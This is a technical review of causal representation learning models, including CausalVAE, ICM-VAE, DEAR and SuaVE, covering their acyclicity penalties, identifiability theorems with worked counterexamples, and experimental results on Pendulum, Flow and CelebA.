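ELBO = E[ log p(x | z) ] − KL( q(e | x, u) ‖ N(0, I) ) − KL( q(z | x, u) ‖ p(z | u) )

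H(A) = trace( (I + c A∘A)ⁿ ) − n

lu = E ‖ u − σ(Aᵀu) ‖²

lm = E Σi ‖ zi − gi( Ai ∘ z ) ‖²

The ELBO penalises noises that deviate from a standard Gaussian and concepts that deviate from a prior centred on the labels. H(A) is the acyclicity penalty for n concepts, where c is a positive constant. The label-fitting term lu trains A to predict each label from the labels of its parents, with a logistic function σ for binary labels, and uses no images. The latent-fitting term lm does the same with the concepts inferred from images. The weights α, β and γ are 1 unless Yang and colleagues specify otherwise.

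### The acyclicity penalty

The number of possible graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables, n, so checking them one by one soon becomes impossible. *DAGs with NO TEARS* (NOTEARS, 2018) replaced the search with a smooth penalty that is zero exactly when the graph has no loops. CausalVAE uses a polynomial version of this penalty, built from powers of B = A∘A, the matrix of squared weights. The i-th diagonal entry of Bᵏ adds up the strengths of all routes of k arrows that start and end at variable i, so these entries are all zero when there are no loops. Powers up to n are enough, because a loop that doesn't repeat a variable has at most n arrows.

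For two variables with weight a in one direction and b in the other, and c = 1, B has a² and b² off the diagonal and zeros on it. Then

(I + B)² = I + 2B + B², with B² = a²b² I

The trace is 2 + 2a²b², so H = 2a²b², which is zero only if one of the arrows is absent. Rey, Navarro and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exploiting Non-Negativity in DAG Structure Learning* that squaring the weights stops a negative loop from cancelling a positive one.

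The squares also make the penalty flat when b = 0, because its slope is 4ab² with respect to a and 4a²b with respect to b. *DAGs with No Fears* (Wei, Gao and Yu, 2020) proves that the slope with respect to every weight is zero at every acyclic graph. The penalty therefore can't hold a weight at exactly zero when moving it away from zero would improve the fit to the data.

We can see the effect by fitting linear equations to the lamp and meter labels by least squares, as the term lu does without the logistic function. At a = 2 and b = 0, the fit still improves as b grows, because the reading helps to predict the brightness. With α = 1, the minimum is near a = 1.90 and b = 0.16, so a loop remains. Raising α to 100 reduces b to about 0.0025, but no finite α makes it zero. Wei and colleagues note that the NOTEARS algorithm doesn't reach an exactly acyclic graph even with a penalty parameter around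 10¹⁶.

The usual procedure is to raise the penalty in stages and delete small weights at the end. As the penalty grows, the loss becomes much steeper in some directions than in others, a difficulty that *On the Convergence of Continuous Constrained Optimization for Structure Learning* (2020) examines. *Optimizing NOTEARS Objectives via Topological Swaps* (2023) gives a three-variable example in which deleting the small weights leaves a wrong graph that isn't even a local optimum among acyclic graphs. Wei and colleagues added a local search that removes, restores and reverses arrows, which typically cut the SHD by at least half.

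Later penalties mainly aim to improve numerical behaviour, according to *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026). For graphs whose weights are all non-negative, Rey and colleagues use a penalty that does not square the weights. With two variables, it can be written −log(1 − ab). Its slope in b is a when b = 0, so a large enough multiplier can hold b at exactly zero. For linear models with equal noise variances, they prove local convergence to the true graph with unlimited data. Few sets of visual concepts would have only non-negative weights, since a shadow can shorten as a lamp rises.

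Least squares also depends on the units of the labels, and no change of penalty fixes this. For the original labels, the graph lamp → meter leaves a total squared error of 1 + 1 = 2, and the reversed graph leaves 5 + 0.2 = 5.2. Dividing the meter's readings by 10 changes these totals to 1.01 and 0.25, so the reversed graph now has the lower error. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (2021) traces this bias through the NOTEARS algorithm, which tends to delete arrows into variables with low variance. A graph fitted to labels in this way may therefore depend partly on whether someone measured an angle in degrees or radians.

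### What the prior identifies

The theory behind CausalVAE comes from the identifiable VAE, or iVAE, of Khemakhem and colleagues. Its prior p(z | u) depends on side information u, which may be a set of labels or the index of an environment. CausalVAE uses labels, and in the simplest version its prior is

p(z | u) = N(z1; u1, 1) × … × N(zn; un, 1)

To see what this adds, suppose that the decoder is invertible and there is no measurement noise. The log-density of an image x with labels u is then −½ Σ (zi(x) − ui)² plus terms that don't involve u. Subtracting its value at u = 0 removes those terms and leaves

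Σi ( ui zi(x) − ½ ui² )

Another model with codes ẑ that matches the image distribution for every u must give the same difference, so Σ ui zi(x) = Σ ui ẑi(x). Setting u = (1, 0) gives z1 = ẑ1, and setting u = (0, 1) gives z2 = ẑ2. The rotation that made the standard VAE's codes ambiguous is ruled out here, because it would move the centres of the prior away from the labels.

In the general iVAE, the centres are unknown functions of u, so another model can rotate the codes and the centres together. *Learning Causally Disentangled Representations via the Principle of Independent Causal Mechanisms* (Komanduri, Wu and colleagues, 2023) restates the resulting guarantee as equivalence up to an invertible linear map, which can still mix the variables. CausalVAE restricts the centres further, since the centre of coordinate i depends only on label i.

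Under Yang and colleagues' theorem, each concept coordinate therefore matches the true one up to scale and shift. One of the theorem's assumptions, that the labels are nonzero, is too weak as stated, because a single set of labels gives only one equation for all n coordinates. The derivation above requires n + 1 sets of labels whose differences point in n independent directions, which a varied dataset would normally supply.

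The argument also compares the density of the same image under different labels. But in the synthetic experiments, the labels are exact measurements of the concepts, so each image has only one possible set of labels. Ordinary supervised learning aligns the coordinates in these experiments, as the encoder learns to predict the labels.

### A factorised prior and a causal graph

The prior makes the concepts independent given the labels, but they can still be causally dependent overall because the labels depend on one another. If z1 and z2 equal the true brightness and reading plus independent prior noise of variance 1, their covariance is still 2. But the variance of z1 is now 2, so regressing z2 on z1 gives a coefficient of 2/2 = 1, half the true strength of the arrow. Smaller prior noise reduces this error. With no noise, the concepts equal the labels, so fitting a graph to the concepts is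 the same as fitting one to the labels.

The two KL terms also conflict. For a picture labelled (1, 3), one term pulls the concepts towards (1, 3), while the other pulls the noises towards (0, 0), which would put the concepts at (0, 0). If the encoder's variances are fixed and we ignore the image, the best compromise for the concepts is (1, 2.5). The formula contains both terms because Yang and colleagues write the joint prior as p(e) p(z | u), as if e and z were independent given the labels, although the causal layer makes each a function of the other.

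The theorem does not identify the graph, because it recovers the noises only up to an invertible matrix, and the graph is the relation between the noises and the concepts. In an appendix, Yang and colleagues conclude that A is identifiable up to a "linear equivalent class". They say that the nonlinear mask layer and the non-Gaussian labels narrow this class down to the true graph, but do not prove this. Assuming equal noise variances would not reliably identify the graph, because the result would depend on the units of the labels.

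### Pendulum, Flow and CelebA

Yang and colleagues created two synthetic datasets, Pendulum and Flow, that later papers have used repeatedly. Pendulum has about 7,000 images of a pendulum, a light and a shadow. The pendulum's angle and the light's position are drawn independently and together determine the shadow's length and position. Flow has about 8,000 images of a cup of water with a ball in it and a hole in its side. The ball's size affects the water height, and the water height and the hole's position affect the outflow.

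In Pendulum, geometry fixes the shadow exactly, so two of the four equations have no noise. This makes the dataset an awkward test for a model that gives every variable its own noise. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (2025) added Gaussian noise to the effects in both datasets so that the data would fit its assumptions. The noise had a standard deviation one tenth of each variable's own.

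The third dataset, CelebA, contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities with yes-or-no labels. Yang and colleagues used two groups of attributes, one with gender, smile, open eyes and open mouth, and the other with age, gender, baldness and beard. Nobody knows the true causal graph behind these photographs, so the "ground truth" is the researchers' judgement.

CausalVAE evaluates its learned coordinates with the maximal information coefficient (MIC) and the total information coefficient (TIC). MIC lays grids of many sizes over a scatter plot of a coordinate against a label, measures how much information the two share on each grid, and takes the highest normalised value. TIC combines the values from all the grids. Both detect curved relationships as well as straight ones. Neither uses the matrix A. A coordinate can also score high against its own label and still carry information about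 other concepts.

The table gives MIC in percent with standard errors. ConditionVAE receives the labels but has no causal layer, while the unsupervised CausalVAE has neither the mask layer nor the label-based prior.

| Dataset | CausalVAE | ConditionVAE | Unsupervised CausalVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 95.1 ± 2.4 | 93.8 ± 3.3 | 21.2 ± 1.4 |
| Flow | 72.1 ± 1.3 | 75.5 ± 2.3 | 22.8 ± 2.7 |
| CelebA (smile) | 83.7 ± 6.2 | 78.8 ± 10.9 | 27.2 ± 5.3 |
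| CelebA (beard) | 92.3 ± 5.6 | 89.8 ± 6.2 | 11.4 ± 1.5 |

Labels account for nearly all of the improvement. The causal layer adds 1.3 points on Pendulum, which is less than either standard error, and the model without a graph scores higher on Flow. TIC follows the same pattern. It is 81.6 with the causal layer and 80.5 without it on Pendulum, and 56.4 with it and 56.5 without it on Flow.

The evidence for the causal layer is a visual comparison of edited images, without error rates. When Yang and colleagues fixed the pendulum's angle, the shadow moved as geometry requires, and editing the shadow did not change the pendulum. In Flow, editing the water height or the outflow with ConditionVAE also changed the ball. Changing the ball's size in CausalVAE also changed the outflow, which is puzzling because the outflow is two arrows away. That would require a second pass through the mask layer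 or a direct arrow in the learned graph.

### How much of the graph came from images

CausalVAE first learns A from the labels alone, before the main training. This stage uses NOTEARS to minimise E ‖ u − Aᵀu ‖² under the acyclicity constraint, while the rest of the model receives no gradient. For the faces, it lasts 10 passes through the data. The main training keeps the label-fitting term, and its latent-fitting term applies to concepts that the prior keeps close to the same labels.

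Yang and colleagues show the learned matrices for the two groups of CelebA attributes. They say one converges to the true graph and the other is almost correct after five passes, but they do not report an SHD. They also do not compare the matrix A before and after the image stage, or train it without images. A causal discovery program given only the labels might well have found the same graph. The encoder and decoder need the images, but the experiments provide no evidence that the images helped in learning the graph.

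### ICM-VAE: a prior with causal structure

Komanduri and colleagues changed both the prior and the mechanisms in their 2023 system, ICM-VAE, named after the principle of independent causal mechanisms. Each concept is

zi = exp(ai) · ei + bi

where neural networks compute ai and bi from the parents of zi. A parent can now change the spread of its child as well as its average. A meter whose errors grow with the brightness would fit this form, whereas CausalVAE only adds noise of fixed size. The new prior follows the graph:

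p(z | u) = product over i of p( zi | parents of zi, ui )

This removes the conflict over causal dependence given the labels. But ICM-VAE takes the graph as an input, so it does not learn the graph, which was the hardest part of CausalVAE's task to verify.

Komanduri and colleagues state a theorem that the model recovers the concepts and their mechanisms up to reordering and a separate transformation of each concept. The theorem assumes a smooth invertible decoder and labels that vary enough to move every parameter of the prior. In the last step of the proof, they claim that fixing the graph rules out any other ambiguity, but the lamp example casts doubt on this. In any model of the permitted form, we can replace the reading z2 with w2 = z2 + z1. The offset b2 may depend on the brightness, so w2 also has the permitted form. The graph is still z1 → w2, the decoder can subtract z1 again, and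 every label produces the same images as before, even though w2 mixes two concepts. CausalVAE's factorised prior would exclude w2, because w2 and z1 vary together even when the labels are fixed. The causal prior fits dependent concepts better, but it does not exclude w2.

The coordinates were still well separated in the experiments. The table shows each model's median DCI disentanglement over three runs. CausalCircuit is a dataset of rendered images in which a robot arm presses buttons that switch on coloured lights. SCM-VAE is an intermediate model with nonlinear equations and a fixed graph.

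| Dataset | iVAE | CausalVAE | SCM-VAE | ICM-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.483 | 0.885 | 0.764 | 0.997 |
| Flow | 0.730 | 0.819 | 0.854 | 0.988 |
| CausalCircuit | 0.745 | 0.886 | 0.867 | 0.982 |

On Pendulum, ICM-VAE also scored higher than CausalVAE on robustness to interventions (0.869 against 0.817). The example of w2 shows that the prior and the graph permit mixed coordinates, so something else in the networks or the training probably favoured the separated ones.

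*Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* (2025) handles causal dependence by choosing different side information. It conditions on some of the true variables, selected so that the others are independent given them. In Pendulum, the shadow's length and position are independent given the angle and the light, so a factorised prior over the shadow variables is correct. The method recovered the variables better in Pendulum than in Flow, where an observed variable it had not selected made the rest harder to separate.

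### Diffusion decoders and later systems

Diffusion models generate an image by removing noise in many small steps, and they produce much sharper images than a VAE. *Causal Diffusion Autoencoders* (Komanduri, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses one as the decoder in CausalDiffAE. The encoder and causal layer supply the concepts, while a separate noise map preserves details of the original image that the concepts omit. The graph is given, and the prior factorises over the labels, as in CausalVAE.

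The most useful comparison is between CausalDiffAE and DisDiffAE, which has a diffusion decoder and labels but no causal graph. Each test changed one concept, generated an image, and used regression networks to estimate the other concepts from it. After an intervention on the pendulum's angle, the average error in shadow length was 0.136 for CausalDiffAE and 0.550 for DisDiffAE, and in shadow position it was 0.146 and 0.474. This is the numerical evidence for the causal layer that the original CausalVAE experiments lacked, but it supports using a correct graph, not learning one. CausalVAE's errors were far larger, for example 24.9 for the angle, against 0.67 for DisDiffAE. Since DisDiffAE has no causal graph, most of that gap must come from image quality or the scale of measurement.

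Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) presented CIDiffuser in *Visual Representation Learning through Causal Intervention for Controllable Image Editing*. This diffusion system is meant to address spurious correlations between attributes, which can make an edit to one feature of a face change an unrelated one. On Pendulum, it had a higher MIC than CausalDiffAE (98.1 against 91.1) but a lower TIC (86.5 against 89.2).

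*FlexCausal* (Jin, Tao and Zhai, 2026) keeps the VAE but changes how the noise is modelled. It fits the distribution of each concept's noise with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that transforms a Gaussian into a more complicated distribution. It also decodes an edited code into an image, encodes that image again and adds a loss for any change in concepts that the edit should have left alone. To edit a concept, it moves the concept along a direction learned from images with high and low labels, since an arbitrary fixed value may fall where the decoder has seen no data. FlexCausal also takes its graph from the user.

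On Pendulum, FlexCausal scored a MIC of 98.9, against 91.1 for CausalVAE. On Filter, a new synthetic dataset whose factors cluster around several values, removing the flow lowered FlexCausal's MIC from 98.9 to 91.9. On CelebA, FlexCausal had a smaller lead for the smile attributes, at 60.3 against 57.7, and CausalVAE was slightly ahead for the age attributes, at 41.8 against 41.6. These CelebA scores are far below the 83.7 and 92.3 that Yang and colleagues reported for CausalVAE on similar attributes. Jin and colleagues used a random subset of 30,000 photographs and their own training runs, so MIC scores can't be compared reliably between the two studies.

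Other recent systems start from Stable Diffusion, a large model that generates images from text. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) leaves the pretrained model unchanged and feeds causally related attributes into it through an added module. *Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space* (Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) learns a latent space from the pretrained model with weak supervision, and proves that edits in such a space can satisfy a consistency condition for counterfactual images. Building on a pretrained model reduces the image training needed and extends causal editing to more realistic pictures.

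## DEAR: a few labels and a partly known graph

CausalVAE needs labels on every training image because it centres its prior on them. In *Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2022), Shen, Liu and colleagues describe DEAR, a system that first appeared in 2020. DEAR uses the labels in a separate term of the loss, so most images can go unlabelled, but users must supply part of the causal graph.

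### What the user supplies

DEAR needs a large set of images, labels on some of them for only the factors the user cares about, and a super-graph. A super-graph is a DAG that contains every true arrow and possibly some false ones, so it may be the true graph itself. The user must know at least a causal ordering, which lists causes before their effects. If that is all the user knows, the super-graph has an arrow from each variable to every later one. For the lamp and meter, the ordering permits one arrow, lamp → meter, and training learns its strength, which may be zero.

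Deleting arrows from a graph without loops can't create a loop, so every graph that training can reach is acyclic and DEAR needs no acyclicity penalty. Shen and colleagues explicitly drop the acyclicity constraint, although Komanduri and colleagues say in their survey that DEAR uses it.

An ordering also shrinks the search. Four variables allow 543 acyclic graphs, but only 64 agree with a given ordering. For six variables the numbers are 3,781,503 and 32,768. The ordering fixes the direction of every possible arrow, so the remaining graphs differ only in which arrows are present. Training still has to fit the strengths of the permitted arrows, a transformation for each factor, the encoder, and the decoder (which Shen and colleagues call a generator).

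### A causal prior for some of the coordinates

The prior turns independent Gaussian noises e into causally related factors:

z = f( (I − Aᵀ)⁻¹ h(e) )

Here A holds the arrow strengths, and f and h act on each coordinate separately. If f is invertible, this is the same as

f⁻¹(z) = Aᵀ f⁻¹(z) + h(e)

so the factors obey linear equations once f⁻¹ has put each of them on a suitable scale. Yu and colleagues had used this form in 2019 for causal discovery among observed variables. Shen and colleagues set h(e) = e and tried two versions of f, a linear one that shifts and rescales each coordinate and a piecewise linear one.

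With h(e) = e, the vector inside f is Gaussian, so a graph with the arrow reversed can again fit the data equally well. If lamp → meter has strength 2 and f leaves both coordinates unchanged, the lamp's variance is 1, the meter's is 5, and their covariance is 2. Meter → lamp with strength 2 gives the same variances and covariance if f divides the lamp's coordinate by √5 and multiplies the meter's by √5. A nonlinear f would not distinguish the two graphs, because either graph could use it. For two variables, then, the direction of the arrow comes entirely from the user's ordering.

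To intervene on a factor, DEAR replaces that factor's equation and recomputes the later factors in causal order. A change therefore reaches all descendants in a single pass, unlike in CausalVAE.

An image also depends on many things that nobody has labelled. Shen and colleagues handle these with a composite prior, in which the first m coordinates follow the causal model and the others follow a standard Gaussian with no graph. The causal model covered six of the 100 coordinates for one set of face attributes, and four of six for Pendulum. Graph VAE has no coordinates outside its graph. Because DEAR's unlabelled coordinates are independent of the labelled ones, its prior can't represent a hidden cause of two labelled factors. Shen and colleagues give the example of late nights, which might cause both eye bags and a chubby look.

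### Adversarial training

DEAR minimises

L = Lgen + λ Lsup

Lgen = KL( q(x, z) ‖ p(x, z) )

The distribution q(x, z) pairs each real image with its encoding, and p(x, z) pairs each z drawn from the prior with the image generated from it. Lsup is the average error of the encoder's named coordinates on the labelled images, measured by cross-entropy or squared error. Because the two terms are separate averages, Lgen can use every image while Lsup uses only the much smaller labelled set. Shen and colleagues set λ to 5, and values from 0.1 to 10 also beat the competing methods.

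Lgen equals the negative ELBO up to a constant. A VAE can compute the ELBO because its encoder, decoder and prior are simple Gaussians. DEAR's generator adds random noise inside its layers, which makes it more expressive but leaves no formula for p(x | z). DEAR therefore uses the method of generative adversarial networks (GANs) and trains another network, the discriminator, to tell encoded pairs (x, z) from generated ones. The discriminator's ideal output is log( q(x, z) / p(x, z) ). DEAR uses the gradients of this output to adjust the encoder, the generator and the causal prior, bringing the two distributions closer together.

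### Why an independent prior works against the labels

Shen and colleagues prove that labels can fail to separate causally related factors when the prior is independent. Because the factors are related, a disentangled encoder returns dependent coordinates. An independent prior never produces such coordinates, so Lgen stays above zero for any generator. An encoder that mixes the factors can return independent coordinates and bring Lgen down to zero, but it makes some error on the labels.

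Let a be the lowest Lgen that a disentangled encoder can reach, and b* its label error. Let b be the lowest label error among models with Lgen = 0. The disentangled model's loss is at least a + λb*, and the best mixed model's loss is λb. The mixed model therefore has a lower loss if b ≤ b*, or if b > b* and λ < a / (b − b*). According to Shen and colleagues, nobody can estimate this threshold in a real application, and a very large λ makes the generative model hard to train. They note that Träuble and colleagues independently proved a similar result for maximum likelihood.

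The lamp and meter show the conflict in numbers. Give the prior independent Gaussian coordinates with the correct variances, 1 and 5, and let the labels be exact. Consider encoders that return z1 and z2 − t z1, so that t = 0 means no mixing. With squared error on the labels, the total loss is

½ log 5 − 0.4 t + 0.1 t² + λ t²

which is lowest at t = 0.2 / (λ + 0.1). That is about 0.18 for λ = 1 and 0.04 for λ = 5. The threshold in the proposition concerns only rivals with Lgen = 0, but in this example a little mixing pays at any finite λ. With the correct causal prior, both terms are lowest at t = 0 and the conflict disappears.

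### What the identifiability result covers

Shen and colleagues prove that, with the causal prior, any encoder that minimises the total loss is disentangled, meaning that each named coordinate is a one-to-one function of one factor. The labels determine which coordinate belongs to which factor. They assume unlimited images and labels, an encoder and generator that can represent any function, and a causal prior flexible enough to match the true distribution of the factors.

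DEAR identifies the factors mainly through the labels. The proof first minimises the label error alone, which makes the encoder predict the expected label for each image (on a logit scale if the loss is cross-entropy). It then shows that the causal prior can match the distribution of these predictions, so fitting the prior does not require the encoder to change them. Shen and colleagues define the true factors as expected labels, so the factor "young" is the probability that a face with those pixels carries the label "young". They state that the result should be read as a counterpart to their result on independent priors, not as "general provable disentanglement", which would require much weaker supervision.

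A fuller version of the theorem also recovers the graph, but it assumes that every setting of the prior with the right distribution has the right arrows. This is reasonable with a correct ordering, because the distribution of the factors then determines each variable's parents as the smallest set of earlier variables given which it is independent of the other earlier ones. Without an ordering, the two graphs for the lamp and meter violate the assumption.

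The assumption about the prior's flexibility doesn't hold exactly even for Pendulum. In the simulator, the shadow's length is proportional to cos(pendulum angle − light angle) / sin(light angle). The prior can represent this formula exactly only if transforming each of the three variables separately turns it into a sum. No such transformations exist, so the prior can only approximate it.

### Accuracy from 100 examples

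The main experiments tested whether DEAR's coordinates help a classifier that has few examples or misleading ones. For CelebA, Shen and colleagues defined a target that is 1 if a face has the labels young, female and wearing makeup and none of the labels receding hairline, chubby and eye bags, and 0 otherwise. They trained each encoder, then trained a small classifier on its output to predict the target. The figure of 100 examples refers only to the classifier's training data. They had already trained the encoder with labels for the six attributes on all 162,770 training images, or on 10% of them in some runs.

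A second test added a spurious correlation. In 80% of the training images, the target agreed with whether the person's mouth was open, but in the test images the two were unrelated. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy across the four combinations of target and mouth, so it is low for a classifier that relies on the mouth.

| Model | Attribute labels | Graph supplied | Accuracy, 100 examples (%) | Accuracy, 10,000 examples (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
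|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network on raw images | None | None | 68.1 | 79.5 | 59.1 |
| Network also trained on the attributes | All | None | 76.8 | 83.8 | 59.2 |
| Supervised VAE | All | None | 77.1 | 79.9 | 60.5 |
| Supervised Graph VAE | All | True graph | 67.9 | 72.1 | 50.5 |
| DEAR, linear | All | True graph | 83.5 | 84.9 | 76.1 |
| DEAR, nonlinear | All | True graph | 84.4 | 85.1 | 77.0 |
| DEAR, linear | 10% | True graph | 78.1 | 79.5 | 71.4 |
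| DEAR, nonlinear | 10% | True graph | 80.3 | 80.9 | 70.4 |
| DEAR, linear | All | Super-graph | 83.7 | 84.9 | 75.0 |
| DEAR, linear | All | Ordering only | 82.8 | 84.4 | 74.0 |

The network trained on raw images is a weak comparison because it never saw the attribute labels. Linear DEAR beat the network that did see them by 6.7 points with 100 examples, but by only 1.2 with 10,000. Its lead in worst-group accuracy was much larger, about 17 points. With a tenth of the labels, DEAR roughly matched or beat the accuracy of the VAE trained with all of them, and was still about ten points ahead in the worst group. A tenth of CelebA is about 16,000 faces, which is still a lot of labels. Shen and colleagues also tested 162 labelled faces, and every method did worse, but DEAR stayed ahead of the VAEs.

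The results on Pendulum were similar. The target was whether the simulator had replaced the correct shadow with a random one, which it did in 20% of the images, and the misleading feature was the background colour. Linear DEAR reached 90.2% accuracy from 100 examples, compared with 84.2% for the supervised VAE. In the worst group, its accuracy was 75.6%, compared with 20.8% for the supervised VAE.

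It is unclear how much of this is due to the causal prior. The CelebA target is a fixed rule applied to the six attributes that the encoder learned to predict, so the test largely measures how well it predicts them. Graph VAE had the same labels and the true graph but did worse on faces than a VAE with no graph, although Graph VAE's latent vector had only 32 coordinates. Shen and colleagues also tested DEAR with an independent prior on MPI3D, a set of images of physical objects whose factors are independent. With about 100 labelled images, DEAR scored 0.96 for disentanglement and a supervised VAE scored 0.58. Neither model had a causal graph, so the advantage must have come from other differences, probably the adversarial training. Testing DEAR with an independent prior on faces would have helped to separate the effect of the causal prior from that of these other differences.

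The evidence specific to the causal prior comes from edited images, as it did for CausalVAE. When Shen and colleagues changed only the coordinate for smiling, the mouth did not open or close, whereas the same edit in a supervised VAE changed both the smile and the mouth opening. When they intervened on smiling and let the change propagate through the causal graph, the mouth opened. DEAR could also generate images of bald women, a combination absent from the training images. All of these pictures were selected, and no error rates accompany them.

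### Which arrows training removed

In most of these experiments, Shen and colleagues supplied the true graph, so only the strength of each arrow had to be learned. The learned strengths had plausible signs. For example, smiling had a positive effect on an open mouth. The researchers then supplied less information and examined how the arrow strengths changed during training.

For the Pendulum dataset, DEAR was given the ordering pendulum angle, light angle, shadow position, shadow length. This ordering permits six arrows, of which four are true. The two false arrows run from the pendulum's angle to the light's angle and from the shadow's position to its length. Their learned strengths fell towards zero over 500 passes through the data, and the strengths of the other four nearly matched those learned with the true graph. A supervised Graph VAE with the same ordering kept the false arrow between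 the angles and missed the true one from the light's angle to the shadow's position.

On CelebA, the result depended on how much Shen and colleagues specified about the graph in advance. When they supplied a super-graph with only some of the false arrows, the weights on those arrows shrank, and deleting small weights essentially gave the expected graph. When they supplied only an ordering of the variables, DEAR removed most of the redundant arrows but learned a strong one from "young" to "gender". Shen and colleagues suggest that selection bias may have linked the two attributes in the dataset. If age and gender are correlated in the data, the prior can represent the correlation only with an arrow between them, so more photographs from the same source would not correct such an error.

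The false arrow barely affected the classifier. Trained on 100 examples, it reached 82.8% accuracy with only the ordering and 83.5% with the true graph. Shen and colleagues see this as robustness to errors in the graph, but it also means that high accuracy is poor evidence that the graph is right.

### Discovery or estimation

When the user supplies the true graph, DEAR estimates the strengths of its arrows. When the user supplies a super-graph or an ordering, DEAR also selects which arrows to keep, which is a limited form of structure learning. Training may weaken a false arrow in the super-graph, but DEAR can't add a true arrow that the user left out, and it never chooses an arrow's direction.

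Shen and colleagues chose this restriction because observational data do not determine a causal graph in general, and because the acyclicity constraint makes optimisation difficult. They argue that people often know an ordering of the factors they want to control, or know that one factor can't directly cause another. Their subject was disentanglement, so they left discovery without prior knowledge of the graph to future work.

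DEAR learns the strengths differently from CausalVAE, which fits its matrix directly to the labels. In DEAR, the labels train only the encoder, and A is trained by matching encoded and generated pairs. Unlabelled images could therefore contribute to the graph, but the experiments do not test whether they did. A simple check would be to regress each label on the labels that precede it in the ordering and compare the surviving arrows with DEAR's.

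### Later uses of graph knowledge

Much of the later work, including Jin and colleagues' FlexCausal, assumes the full graph is known. *Towards Causal Representation Learning with Observable Sources as Auxiliaries* also assumes this, and names partial knowledge of the graph as a direction for future research.

In *Causal Component Analysis*, Liang, Kekić and colleagues (2023) study how well latent variables can be recovered when the graph is fully known but there are no labels. Their method uses several datasets, each collected under an intervention on a known latent variable. They prove that one perfect intervention per variable, plus data collected without interventions, recovers every variable up to an elementwise transformation if each intervention changes the variable's distribution enough. With soft interventions, a learned coordinate may still mix a variable with its ancestors.

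In the earlier counterexample to ICM-VAE's theorem, knowing that the arrow runs from lamp to meter did not exclude the mixed coordinate w2 = z2 + z1. If somebody feeds the meter random numbers, z2 becomes independent of the brightness but w2 does not, so this perfect intervention excludes w2. Making the meter less sensitive, so that z2 = 0.5 z1 + e2, does not exclude w2, because w2 = 1.5 z1 + e2 still fits the known graph. Even knowing the whole graph leaves most of the problem unsolved because, as Liang and colleagues point out, there are only finitely many graphs for a given number of variables but typically infinitely many wrong representations.

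For observed variables, *A Knowledge-Informed Pretrained Model for Causal Discovery* (2026) uses a rough prior graph as guidance without enforcing its exact edges. Doing the same in a latent model could reduce the damage from an arrow the user wrongly left out. *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement* (2025) instead estimates the ordering and the graph from data from several environments.

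## Environments in which causal strengths change: SuaVE

SuaVE (structural causal variational autoencoder) tries to learn the latent variables, their graph and the decoder together from images or other measurements sorted by environment, such as the day or laboratory they came from. It uses neither the human concept labels that CausalVAE and DEAR rely on nor the partial graph that DEAR also needs. Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Identifying Weight-Variant Latent Causal Models*, first posted in 2022 and published in a revised form in 2026.

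### Scaling, permutation and transitivity

Liu and colleagues name three ways in which data fail to determine the latent variables. Two of these, scaling and permutation, change only the variables' units and order and leave the graph intact. Because the order is arbitrary, SuaVE, like Graph VAE, fixes one before training and allows arrows only from earlier variables to later ones.

Transitivity, in which the decoder absorbs an arrow, does the real damage. As with the less sensitive meter, a second environment with a different weight rules out the rival model without an arrow. Suppose that somebody reverses the meter's wiring, so that z2 = −z1 + e2, and takes a second set of pictures with the same camera. If the shared decoder absorbs 2 z1, the rival's second variable is −3 z1 + e2 in the new environment, so an arrow remains. Its size is still open, because the decoder can absorb any fixed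 amount:

| Learned second variable | Weight, original wiring | Weight, reversed wiring |
|---|---|---|
| z2 | 2 | −1 |
| z2 − 2 z1 | 0 | −3 |
| z2 + z1 | 3 | 0 |

The weight falls by 3 in every row, and the data show only this change, not the weight's absolute value. Liu and colleagues therefore assume a reference setting, u = 0, at which every weight is zero. They concede that this assumption, unlike their others, is neither weak nor natural. In their example, the data are cell images, the latent variables are groups of proteins, and certain compounds block the interactions between groups.

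### The model and its training objective

With u for the environment, the model is

ei ~ N( mi(u), vi(u) )

zi = Σj<i λji(u) zj + ei

x = f(z, ε)

The means, variances and weights may all change with u. The decoder f is smooth, invertible and the same for every u, and ε is independent noise. Unlike the iVAE prior, which makes the latent variables independent given u, this prior keeps the causal arrows between them.

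SuaVE maximises

E[ log p(x | z, u) ] − KL( q(z | x, u) ‖ p(z | u) ) − γ1 Σ |λji(0)| − γ2 Σ |λ′ji(0)|

The first two terms are the ELBO. The encoder follows the same order of variables and has its own weights λ′. The last two terms push both sets of weights towards zero at the reference setting.

### What the theorem promises

The Gaussian noise for each latent variable has two parameters, so n latent variables have 2n noise parameters. The theorem requires at least 2n + 1 environments in which these parameters vary in 2n independent ways. A similar condition on the distribution of z requires k + 1 environments, where k is 2n if the graph has no arrows and n + n(n + 1)/2 if every pair of variables is joined. Under this second condition, the lamp and meter would need six environments, and five fully connected variables would need 21.

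If the weights also vanish at u = 0, then by the theorem each learned coordinate equals one true variable up to scale and shift. Causal discovery methods for observed variables can then find the graph up to Markov equivalence, assuming faithfulness. They can find the full graph if the mechanisms change independently of one another.

The proof has three steps. The first recovers the noises by comparing the log-density of one image across environments, which cancels the decoder's contribution, much as in the argument for iVAE. The second applies the same comparison to z and shows that the learned variables are an affine function of the true ones. The third uses the reference condition, which is meant to remove any remaining mixing.

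The proof's first step has a gap because it treats the noises behind an image as the same in every environment. For an image with brightness 1 and reading 3, the meter error is 3 − 2 = 1 under the original wiring but 3 + 1 = 4 under the reversed wiring, so the terms do not cancel as the proof requires.

The gap matters, because the lamp and meter provide a counterexample. Suppose that in the reference environment the arrow is absent and both noises have variance 1. Now rotate the variables:

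w1 = (z1 + z2)/√2

w2 = (z2 − z1)/√2

In the reference environment, w1 and w2 are again independent. In every other environment they are jointly Gaussian, so w2 is a multiple of w1 plus independent Gaussian noise. If the noise variances stay at 1, the multiple is 0.4 under the original wiring and 1 under the reversed wiring. The rotated model has linear Gaussian relations, a fixed decoder and a weight that is zero at the reference setting. It satisfies the theorem's conditions and fits the pictures perfectly, but both of its coordinates mix the lamp with the meter.

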